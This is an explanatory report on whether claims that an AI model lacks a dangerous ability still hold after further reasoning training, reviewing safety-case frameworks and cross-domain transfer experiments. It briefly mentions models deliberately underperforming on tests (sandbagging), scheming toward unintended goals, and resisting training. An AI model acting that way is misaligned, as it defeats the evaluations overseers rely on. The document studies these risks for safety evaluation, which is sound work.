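# Cross-domain effects of reasoning training on claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability

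## What an inability claim says, and how an update can leave it untested

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. If a model does badly enough on these tests, its developer can make an inability claim, which is a claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a given serious harm. The claim describes the model as it was when tested. The developer usually continues training the model, very often on mathematics, computer code and general reasoning, and releases a new version. If the developer repeats the mathematics and coding tests but not the biology tests, the claim about biology rests on tests of an older version that most users no longer have. Whether the claim holds for the new version depends on how much training in one subject changes performance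 in another, which researchers call transfer.

### How developers build a model and keep changing it

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining they run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$, training pushes down the quantity

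$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. No subject appears in the formula. The network picks up organic chemistry, French grammar and Python in the same way, to the extent that they help it predict text. The scale is hard to picture. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take as their example of a current model a network of a trillion weights, pretrained with $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.

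A pretrained network continues text well and follows instructions badly, so developers add post-training. In supervised fine-tuning they apply the same formula to a smaller collection of good answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it comes from a computer program, which checks whether the final number matches the known solution, or whether the code passes its tests, and returns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. Training then raises the expected reward

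$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

by making each token in a successful attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ slightly more probable. Nobody prescribes the steps in between. Models trained in this way tend to settle into long written-out reasoning, in which they try an approach, check it and go back.

Mathematics and code suit this method because they supply huge numbers of problems that a machine can mark in seconds, whereas checking whether a biology protocol works takes a laboratory and several days. Post-training is also cheaper than pretraining a large model from scratch, which takes months, because it starts from weights the developer already has. Business customers also pay well for models that write software. A developer can therefore release several versions a year from one pretrained network, each with more reinforcement learning than the last.

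A targeted update is further training of an existing model on data or tasks from chosen subjects. The word "targeted" describes only the training material. A model does not keep algebra and virology in separate weights, so training it on algebra problems changes weights it also uses to answer questions about viruses. Those answers might get better, get worse or stay the same, and a developer cannot tell which from the list of training subjects alone.

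### The standard structure of an inability argument

Developers and government testers increasingly justify calling a model safe with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to advanced AI and gave the inability argument the form that most later writers start from. The argument consists of six claims and fails if any one of them does.

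The first is that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, must have worked out the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained the system, for instance if anyone could download its weights.

Nobody can safely test whether a model will help to build a weapon, so the red team next designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail at the harmful act. To test whether terrorists could use a chatbot as a guide to making a bioweapon, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it answers more than 50% of a set of related questions correctly. To test whether an AI system could survive and earn money on the internet by itself, they suggest checking whether it can use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. If the proxy is a good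 one, a model that cannot answer the bioweapon questions would be useless to a terrorist, but a model that can answer them may be useless too.

A score on a proxy task has to be compared with a threshold. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a dangerous field at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Some also set a lower alert threshold to give warning before the model reaches the capability threshold.

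Two further claims deal with how hard the testers tried. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning to perform them, and the fine-tuning must be of a kind that reliably brings out hidden ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Without it, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Clymer and colleagues regarded supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best method available in 2024. They trusted a failure after reinforcement learning less, because that method strengthens behaviour that already leads to reward and does little to make a model search intelligently for new behaviour. They also noted that supervised fine-tuning can miss an ability if the model can do the task in a way the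 demonstrations don't show, the demonstrations are too few or too alike, the optimisation fails, or a sufficiently advanced system resists the training. They acknowledged that the assumptions behind the method were "currently not well understood".

The developer must next argue that the system will stay incapable of the proxy tasks even as it learns or is modified during the deployment window, the period the safety case is meant to cover. An update can undermine this claim. Clymer and colleagues give two examples. A model that cannot help with biological weapons might keep learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infer steps that it had missed. Or a developer might publish the weights, and somebody else might train the model on data that brings out new abilities. In the first example the new material comes straight from the dangerous field, and in the second the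 person doing the training means to produce the ability. Neither example covers a developer who improves the model's mathematics and has no interest in biology.

Clymer and colleagues offer two remedies. Developers can keep measuring the model's abilities after release, which helps only if they still control the weights and can withdraw the model. Or they can forecast its abilities, for example by extrapolating from what a given amount of training compute usually yields, and show that the model would still fall well short of the dangerous ability. Both remedies require measurements or predictions about the modified model, and the subject of the modification does not count as evidence in either.

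The last claim is that the red team can compete with real attackers at finding strategies. This is hard to support because outsiders keep inventing better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools or work in steps.

### The same step in a template for cyberattacks

The most detailed public version of such an argument concerns computer security. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's plain summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, describes the argument as the reasoning people already rely on, without stating it, whenever they cite capability tests as evidence of safety.

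The template begins with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with no security training, uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the system does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden string of characters. Goemans and colleagues want to base the pass mark on experiments that measure how well people at each level do without help. They give two reasons that tests may underestimate the AI system's ability. Testers may not try hard enough, or the system may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging.

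Goemans and colleagues do not make the modification step a separate claim in their template. It is left to three other provisions. A revision protocol sets out how to update the safety case when circumstances change, but it belongs to the part of the argument about novel kinds of attack and is meant to be triggered by news from monitoring the outside world. Testers also follow public leaderboards to learn which enhancements other people are applying to similar models. Finally, the developer sets the thresholds conservatively, so that some improvement in real use does not amount to a dangerous ability. All three provisions were designed with attackers and scaffolding in mind, and only the conservative thresholds could catch the effects of further training by the developer in a subject outside security.

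Buhl and colleagues address the problem more directly. In their illustrative safety case, the developer allows in advance for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training that uses upwards of a tenth of the pretraining compute ($10^{25}$ operations in their example), after which a new safety case is due. They measure the training allowance by the amount of training, regardless of its subject. They present it as a sketch and do not vouch for the figure.

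### The carry-over argument

A developer who wants to keep an old inability result after an update, without retesting, needs a reason why the result still holds. The most natural reason is that the update was about something else. The full argument is as follows.

1. Before the update, the developer measured the model below the capability threshold, with adequate elicitation.
2. The developer aimed the update at another subject.
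3. Training on that subject does not raise ability in the dangerous field enough to matter.
4. So the old result stands.

We call this the carry-over argument. We call an inability claim untouched when the update's training data and tasks did not come from the field the claim is about.

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical model named Larch in March on 120 questions about why biology laboratory procedures fail and how to fix them. The developer has set its capability threshold at 60%, the average score of working specialists. With fine-tuning, search tools and many attempts per question, Larch scores 38%, and the developer publishes an inability claim for biology. In May, the developer trains Larch on 400,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, and its score on competition mathematics rises from 52% to 81%. Nobody tests the new version on the biology questions, and the developer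 states in the release notes that the March biology findings still apply because the update contained no biology.

Every factual statement in those release notes may be true, but the argument for the inability claim also needs a premise they leave out. Write $s$ for Larch's best biology score in March, $T$ for the threshold and $\Delta$ for the change in that score from the May training. The claim still holds if $s + \Delta < T$, which with these numbers means that $\Delta$ must be smaller than 22 points. The notes give $s$ from the March test but no value for $\Delta$, only a list of training subjects. Readers who find the notes convincing have assumed, without noticing, that mathematics training has little effect on biology scores, which is a general empirical claim about how models respond to training.

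The premise also allows mathematics training to have some effect on biology, which makes it easier for the developer to defend. A gain of 5 points would show that training in one subject can affect another, but the claim about Larch would still be true. The safety margin, the distance between a model's best measured performance and the threshold, therefore matters as much as the amount of transfer. A developer with a margin of 3 points would need a far stronger premise than one with a margin of 22.

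There is a case for the premise. Algebra problems contain no facts about pathogens, and much dangerous work depends on facts and practical know-how that few people write down. Repeating the tests is also expensive, especially the experiments in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Goemans and colleagues count these among the most expensive and hardest to run well. A company that releases a new version every few weeks could not repeat all the tests each time.

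The nature of the tasks counts against the premise. Working out why a procedure failed takes knowledge of biology, but also the ability to keep several possible causes in mind, rule some out and calculate concentrations correctly. If Larch lost marks in March because it lacked the facts, more mathematics training will probably not help it much. If it had the facts but lost track of its reasoning partway through, mathematics training may have fixed that problem. We cannot tell which was the case from the total score of 38%.

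The first premise can also fail, which is easier to overlook. The March testers found that certain prompts and a certain computing budget got the best results from the March version of Larch. The May version may respond better to other prompts, or gain much more from extra time to reason. Whether elicitation is adequate depends on the model, so a method that was adequate in March may not be adequate for the May version.

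It can also be unclear whether an update trains the ability that a claim covers. Mathematics is far from virology, but programming is close to cyberattack, because ordinary programming data contain bugs, security fixes and explanations of both. A developer may sincerely describe an update as software engineering training when part of it was training in cyberattack.

### Inability and refusal

An inability claim concerns what a model can do, not what it will do when asked. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may decline a task it could perform. Clymer and colleagues explain the difference with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe because of inability. If the robber is an adult who does not steal, it is safe because of trustworthiness, which is a different argument with different evidence. A model that knows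 how to culture a pathogen but declines to explain it resembles the honest adult. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe because of control, meaning that safety depends on outside restrictions.

Refusals can make a model that has an ability look like one that lacks it. If Larch refuses to answer half of the biology questions, the testers will mark those as wrong, and the score will understate what it can do. Testers avoid this by fine-tuning the refusals away or by testing a version that never had refusal training.

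Post-training can change a model's refusals and its ability at the same time. Suppose that in March Larch refused nine out of ten biology questions in ordinary use and scored 38% with its refusals removed. If the May version refuses only half of them and still scores 38% with refusals removed, users will get more biology out of it, which could be mistaken for evidence that mathematics training had taught it biology, even though its ability has not changed. The inability claim still holds because it never relied on refusals, but the developer's safeguards need attention. Now suppose instead that the May version still refuses nine in ten and scores 65% with refusals removed. Ordinary users will notice no difference, but the inability claim is now false. Evidence of transfer therefore has to come from comparing the two versions with refusals removed from both and the same care taken over elicitation.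 Changes in what the model says in everyday chat are poor evidence for or against transfer.

### How far developers can still rely on inability

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as AI systems became more capable. They rated tests for dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. Staff at the AI Security Institute also advise lowering confidence in an inability argument as test results approach the threshold, when doubts about the tests, the thresholds and possible sandbagging matter more.

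Papers from 2026 are more critical, and several raise the question of how long a result stays valid. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both expert-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in a sense that matters for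 deployment. They held the document to the standard of a deployment decision, though they could not establish that Google DeepMind had used it for one.

Their comments on how long an inability claim holds apply directly to updates. The reviewers report that, according to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the developer can assume that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the corresponding capability threshold. This resembles the carry-over argument, but extends a result across time instead of across subjects. The reviewers object that the developer will meanwhile be working to build many of these abilities, since situational awareness and some of what underlies stealth also make a product more useful. They want every safety case to state which observations would make it invalid. The same worry applies to general reasoning,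 which developers try to improve with every release and which most dangerous tasks require.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on traditional safety engineering to criticise much of the AI literature for treating a system as safe because the developer tested it at release and found no problem. They point out that aircraft makers instead rely on a record of design decisions from the start of development through to decommissioning, in which testing is one step. By this standard, it counts in the carry-over argument's favour that it appeals to a decision made during development, the choice of training subjects. But an engineer would also have to analyse the hazards that choice creates, and the argument omits this analysis because its purpose is to avoid looking at the dangerous field.

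Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and put the point about updates more bluntly. They write that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through fine-tuning, retraining and new tools, and that "these changes invalidate static evidence". Taken literally, this goes too far, and they offer no measurements to support it. The March result is still true of the March version of Larch, and it is some evidence about the May version because the two are closely related, but it is no longer a direct test of the model in use.

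Companies that buy access to a model are in the worst position to judge how far the old evidence still applies. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without telling them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics firm's decision about using an AI agent to write code for its machines, starting from Google DeepMind's scheming case. They had to treat growth in the model's abilities during the period of the claim as a separate challenge to the firm's own argument. They found that such customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, but that developers do not currently release them.

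## Training on one subject and testing on others

The third premise of the carry-over argument is that training on one subject does not raise ability in a dangerous field enough to matter. Researchers can test a harmless version of this premise by training a model on mathematics alone and comparing its science, coding and logic scores before and after. Several groups have done this since 2025 with openly available models, and in nearly all of their experiments, training on one subject changed scores in others. Their results differ on the size of the change and sometimes on its direction, and a developer who wants to keep relying on an old inability result needs to know both.

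### The cross-domain grid

The standard experiment starts with several identical copies of one model. The researchers train one copy only on mathematics, another only on code, and so on, and then give every copy every test. The results fill a grid with training subjects down the side and test subjects along the top. If $s_{0j}$ is the starting score on test $j$ and $s_{ij}$ the score after training on subject $i$, each cell holds

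$$\Delta_{ij} = s_{ij} - s_{0j}.$$

The diagonal cells, where the training and test subjects match, show how well the model learned what it practised. The off-diagonal cells show transfer, the effect of training in one subject on performance in another. The release notes for Larch, the hypothetical model of the previous section, were written on the assumption that the number in one off-diagonal cell, for mathematics training and a biology test, was small.

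The copies start from the same weights, so differences within a column come from the training subject, apart from chance. Two commercial models usually differ in pretraining, size and post-training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training subject.

The main experiments below use the same training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, usually eight or sixteen, and a program gives each answer a reward $R$. Each answer then receives an advantage

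$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The larger an answer's advantage, the more training raises its probability. If all eight are wrong, no answer stands out and the model learns nothing from that problem.

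### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

The widest grid comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. For the grid, they took 3,000 problems from each subject and trained copies of two base models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Base models have been through pretraining but not post-training.

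Mathematics, code and science scores rose even when the training was on another subject, but logic, simulation and table scores rose substantially only after training on the subject itself. The larger model showed nearly the same pattern, with somewhat more transfer to tables. Within a subject, training on other subjects helped with easier tests, such as MATH500 (500 competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises), but much less with harder ones, such as the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and hardly at all with the hardest.

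Two choices by Cheng and colleagues affect how far this grid can be trusted. They rescaled each column between its worst and best result, so the colours in their chart show how the training subjects rank but not how many points were gained. They also kept the version from each training run with the best average across all the tests, which favours versions whose gains had spread to other subjects.

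In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the numbers for a smaller grid. They trained Qwen3-4B, a base model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The table shows the change in percentage points from the first training step to the last. The science test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

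| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any one subject raised scores in all of them. The mathematics score rose by at least 18 points whatever the model practised, while the logic and puzzle scores rose little without practice in the subject itself. The effects also depended on direction, with science training adding 21 points in mathematics but mathematics training adding only 9 in science. Mathematics training raised science scores the least, which is surprising because the subjects are closely related, and puzzle training raised them twice as much.

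Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found transfer in a model that had already been through post-training. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate and mark reasoning problems of adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others, with three independent runs per test. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model made little progress at the games. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 cross-category tests they published and fell by at most 2.3 points in the other three. All 16 tests come from the same library as the training tasks, so the model may have benefited from learning the library's answer format.

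### Gains that come from answering in the right form

The suspicion applies more widely, because some of the starting scores in these experiments are too low to measure knowledge. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%, but Qwen3-4B began at about 10%. Base models follow instructions badly, and grading programs count answers they cannot parse as wrong. After mathematics training the model scored 19.6%, still below chance. Much of the 9-point gain in science could therefore have come from the model finishing its answers in a readable form.

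Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) help to separate the two effects in *Can One Domain Help Others?* by training both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions. They used 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a general mathematics collection, and tested the models on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The base model's puzzle average rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, while its coding average fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on a narrower set of arithmetic problems, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, raised the puzzle average to 21.1% but lowered the coding average to 29.6%.

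Most of the puzzle gain came from Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. The base model scored 0.3% on them before mathematics training on DeepScaleR and 21.5% after. The Instruct model scored 31.5% before the same training and 29.7% after. Training the base model on code alone raised its Zebra score to 31.2%. The most likely explanation is that the base model could already solve a fair number of these puzzles and that almost any training with graded answers taught it to present the solutions properly.

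The result on the other puzzle test, knights-and-knaves, is harder to explain away. In these puzzles, the solver must decide who is lying and who is telling the truth. Mathematics training raised the Instruct model's score from 10.1% to 25.0%, a larger gain than the base model's.

The fall in coding also combines two opposite results. After DeepScaleR training, the base model improved from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but dropped from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code call for different kinds of reasoning, but that cannot fully explain why one coding score rose and the other fell. When they trained on code and tested on mathematics, they traced the base model's losses partly to inconsistent formatting, which stopped the marking program from finding the answer. The same code training raised the Instruct model's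 scores by 3 points on MATH500 and 7 on knights-and-knaves.

Formatting can also hide an ability that a model still has. Li and colleagues trained the Instruct model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, wrapping each question in a template, fixed text that tells the model how to lay out its reasoning and answer. With the same template at test time, the model scored 73.2% on MATH500, but with the standard Qwen template it scored 1.8%. If Larch's developer reused the March prompts on the May version, it could record a decline in biology because of formatting, even if the model's ability had grown.

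These findings help the developer's case in one respect. If testers elicited the old model's ability properly, their results already include the easy gains from formatting, so a later update cannot add those gains again. Grids that start from base models therefore tend to overstate the change that matters for an inability claim. Results from models that could already follow instructions are a better guide, and they show smaller gains on some tests and losses on others. But the 15-point rise on knights-and-knaves and the 29-point rise in algebra both came from such models.

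### How much of a gain in mathematics carries over

Many open models owe their high mathematics scores to some form of reasoning training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 of them on three groups of four tests each: mathematics, other reasoning and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. To compare models they defined a transferability index. For a group of $n$ tests, they first average the relative gain over the starting model. With $s_{0j}$ as the starting score on test $j$ and $s_j$ as the score after training, the average is

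$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{s_j - s_{0j}}{s_{0j}}.$$

They then divide the average for the other reasoning tests by the average for mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100\times\frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 100 means that other reasoning improved, in relative terms, as much as mathematics did. A negative index means that other reasoning got worse while mathematics got better.

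The models in this survey differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion weights, using 47,000 problems, all in mathematics. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. They trained two more by supervised fine-tuning on solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the correct answer. One of these two copies learned from long solutions written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, and the other from solutions written with that mode off. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on the other reasoning tests.

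| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, thinking mode | Fine-tuning, no thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (health-care licensing exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

For the reinforcement learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. The first is from the 2024 AIME, where the score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, and $(55.7-13.0)/13.0 = 3.28$. The relative gains in the table above were 0.35, 0.37, 5.11 and 0.07, which average 1.48. Dividing 1.48 by 1.76 gives an index of about 84. The paper reports 79.6, but the difference does not change the conclusion. For the non-reasoning tests, the same calculation gives 29.3, matching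 the paper.

Nearly all of the index of 84 comes from ACPBench, without which it would be about 15. The model's starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions again looks like a failure to answer in the required form, and a low starting score makes the relative gain very large. The copy trained without thinking mode has a reported index of 741.5, although it got worse at programming and at the health-care exams, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this copy.

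An index of this kind is useful for judging training efficiency, but a safety case needs the change in points, which can be compared with the safety margin. After training only on mathematics, the reinforcement learning copy gained 15 points in graduate science, 11 in programming and under 3 in health care.

All three copies improved on GPQA and on planning. But the two fine-tuned copies did worse in programming and health care, and much worse on the non-reasoning tests. On a test of following explicit instructions, the copy trained on long solutions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement learning copy stayed at about 70%. Huan and colleagues give the example of a request to write a resignation email to a boss. A fine-tuned copy generated thousands of tokens about how to interpret the instructions, while the reinforcement learning copy wrote the email.

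They also measured how far each kind of training had moved the model's next-token probabilities from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Reinforcement learning improved the model more broadly while changing it less. On mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after fine-tuning without thinking mode.

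The paper's abstract reports that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. This holds for the non-reasoning tests, where 10 of the 15 models with a published index got worse, including all nine trained by supervised fine-tuning. But on the reasoning tests outside mathematics, 14 of the 15 improved. Most of the dangerous tasks that developers worry about, such as planning an attack or finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, look more like these reasoning tests, so the abstract's claim is more reassuring than the data behind it.

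A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, revises the explanation and attributes the transfer to on-policy training, whether by reinforcement learning or supervised learning. In on-policy training, a model learns from text it produced itself, while off-policy training often uses prepared examples, perhaps written by a stronger model, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide by the AI company Thinking Machines. If the revised explanation is right, developers need to consider how a model was trained, as well as on what, to judge whether an update will affect its abilities in other fields. In that case, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a standard method for training reasoning models, is among the kinds of training most likely to transfer, because it is on-policy.

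### Updating a model that has already learned the other subject

The model a developer updates has usually had some training in every major subject already, so a base model at the start of post-training is a poor stand-in for it. Yang and colleagues came closer to this situation by training Qwen3-4B on subjects in sequence. Training on science brought it to 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics lowered its science score to 25.4%. Further training on logic or puzzles instead left it at 37.5%. When mathematics came before science, the model reached 40.8% in science, slightly better than with science alone.

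Logic performance was fragile in the same way. A model trained on logic scored 88.1% on the logic test, and 83.0% after further training on science. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% on logic, even though logic came last. Yang and colleagues give no detailed mechanism for these effects, and some of their results differ between tables. The model trained only on mathematics, for example, scores 66.3% on MATH500 in one table and 82.8% in another, with no explanation, so only comparisons within a single table are safe.

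Cheng and colleagues found losses from a different cause when they compared training on a full mixture of mathematics problems with training on a filtered set of mostly harder ones. The harder set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%, with a sharp drop after about 100 training steps. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, barely changed.

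A loss supports the carry-over argument, since a model that was incapable before the update and has got worse is still incapable. However, a lower test score does not always mean less ability, as the collapse from 73.2% to 1.8% under a different template shows, and a person who could fine-tune the model might recover much of what the new training had suppressed. A company that sees its science scores drop by 13 points will also probably mix science problems back into the training before release, and both studies found that mixing works. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a mixture of mathematics, science and logic gave 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, higher than training on either subject alone. But an update that includes science problems may affect a claim about biology or chemistry.

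### Why the results disagree

Several of these experiments use GPQA, so readers can compare the effect of mathematics training on the same science test. The next table lists the reinforcement learning results on GPQA and, where the researchers used it, on HeadQA, a test drawn from health-care licensing exams.

| Model before mathematics training | GPQA, before → after (%) | HeadQA, before → after (%) | Reported by |
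|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.5 → 4.5 | 28.2 → 28.3 | Huan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.4 → 5.6 | 32.9 → 33.7 | Huan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5 → 29.3 | 38.4 → 34.1 | Huan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.2 → 39.1 | 37.3 → 38.4 | Huan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.8 → 52.5 | 38.4 → 38.0 | Huan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.6 → 57.7 | 37.6 → 40.2 | Huan and colleagues |
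| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 → 19.6 | not tested | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, already trained on science | 38.3 → 25.4 | not tested | Yang and colleagues |

Changes in graduate science scores range from a loss of 13 points to a gain of nearly 19. Some of the spread is noise, because the most used version of GPQA has only 198 questions, which gives a score near 40% a standard error of about 3.5 points. Noise does not explain why some scores rose by 15 points and others fell by 10. Scores on the health-care exams, which reward recall more than calculation, moved by less than 5 points in every case. The next section discusses how far missing knowledge keeps an inability claim valid after reasoning training.

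Part of the disagreement comes from the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama 1.1, with standard errors of about 0.7. On a test of school word problems, both gained half a point, well within the noise. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier experiments had also found unusually strong effects in Qwen models and weaker ones in other families. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from Qwen, so those results may overstate what a developer should expect from its own model, or may not apply to it at all.

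Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both propose that a model improves more in a subject after training on others if it saw a lot of that subject in pretraining. Mathematics, code and science make up a large part of the web and of the collections that developers assemble, unlike artificial logic puzzles. The proposal fits both grids, but neither group measured how much of each subject the Qwen models had read, and Yang and colleagues say that they cannot separate this cause from shared knowledge between subjects or from the dynamics of training. If the proposal is correct, claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are less secure in fields with a large published literature, such as molecular biology and software vulnerabilities, because training on other subjects is more likely to improve the model there.

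Two of the studies contradict each other because they used different tests. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics does little for logic, while Li and colleagues found that it helps with puzzles. Both used Zebra puzzles, but Cheng and colleagues generated a new set, on which two published mathematics-trained models of the same size, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, scored about 1%. Li and colleagues' own mathematics-trained model scored 21% on an existing set. A test that is far too hard for a model will show no transfer even if the model has improved.

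The difficulty of dangerous-capability tests gives the developer's claim some support. A good proxy task for a serious harm should be hard, and scores on the hard tests in these grids changed least. But difficulty depends on the model. A much larger model may solve problems that a model with 7 billion weights cannot, and the larger of the two models in the Guru grid already showed somewhat more transfer to tables. An update that could not affect scores on a dangerous-capability test two years ago may affect them now.

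Results also differ between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the direction of the difference varies by test. A developer who trained a model on solutions copied from a stronger one might see its coding decline and its science improve after the same update.

### The distance from these experiments to a dangerous field

None of the grid studies made the comparison that Larch's developer needed, which was a dangerous-capability test before and after training on mathematics or code alone. The closest tests they used were GPQA, which mixes biology and chemistry questions with physics, and HeadQA, which includes pharmacology. Neither tests whether a model can plan or carry out anything harmful. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but not the ability to find or exploit weaknesses in other people's software.

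The models were also small, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, compared with a trillion in the example frontier model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. The controlled experiments trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of problems, whereas a company preparing a commercial release can use far more, for far longer. A 3,000-problem run cannot establish whether transfer grows or shrinks with more training. The tests were mostly questions with a single checkable answer. A long task such as a network intrusion can fail at any step, so gains on short questions may not add up to success on the whole task.

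There is also no theory that would let a developer predict the missing result. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied how a model with 7 billion weights, trained only on puzzles after pretraining, transfers what it learned to mathematics. They call the conditions for transfer, and the reasons for it, "under-explored".

Training on one subject regularly changes scores in others, by 10 points or more in several of the science results above, so the absence of biology from the training data is weak evidence about a biology score. If points on one test could stand for points on another, none of the GPQA changes in the table would have erased Larch's 22-point margin, but two would have erased a 10-point margin. The starting models in those two cases, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, had not been through post-training, and the gains might have been smaller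 if testers had first brought out the models' best performance.

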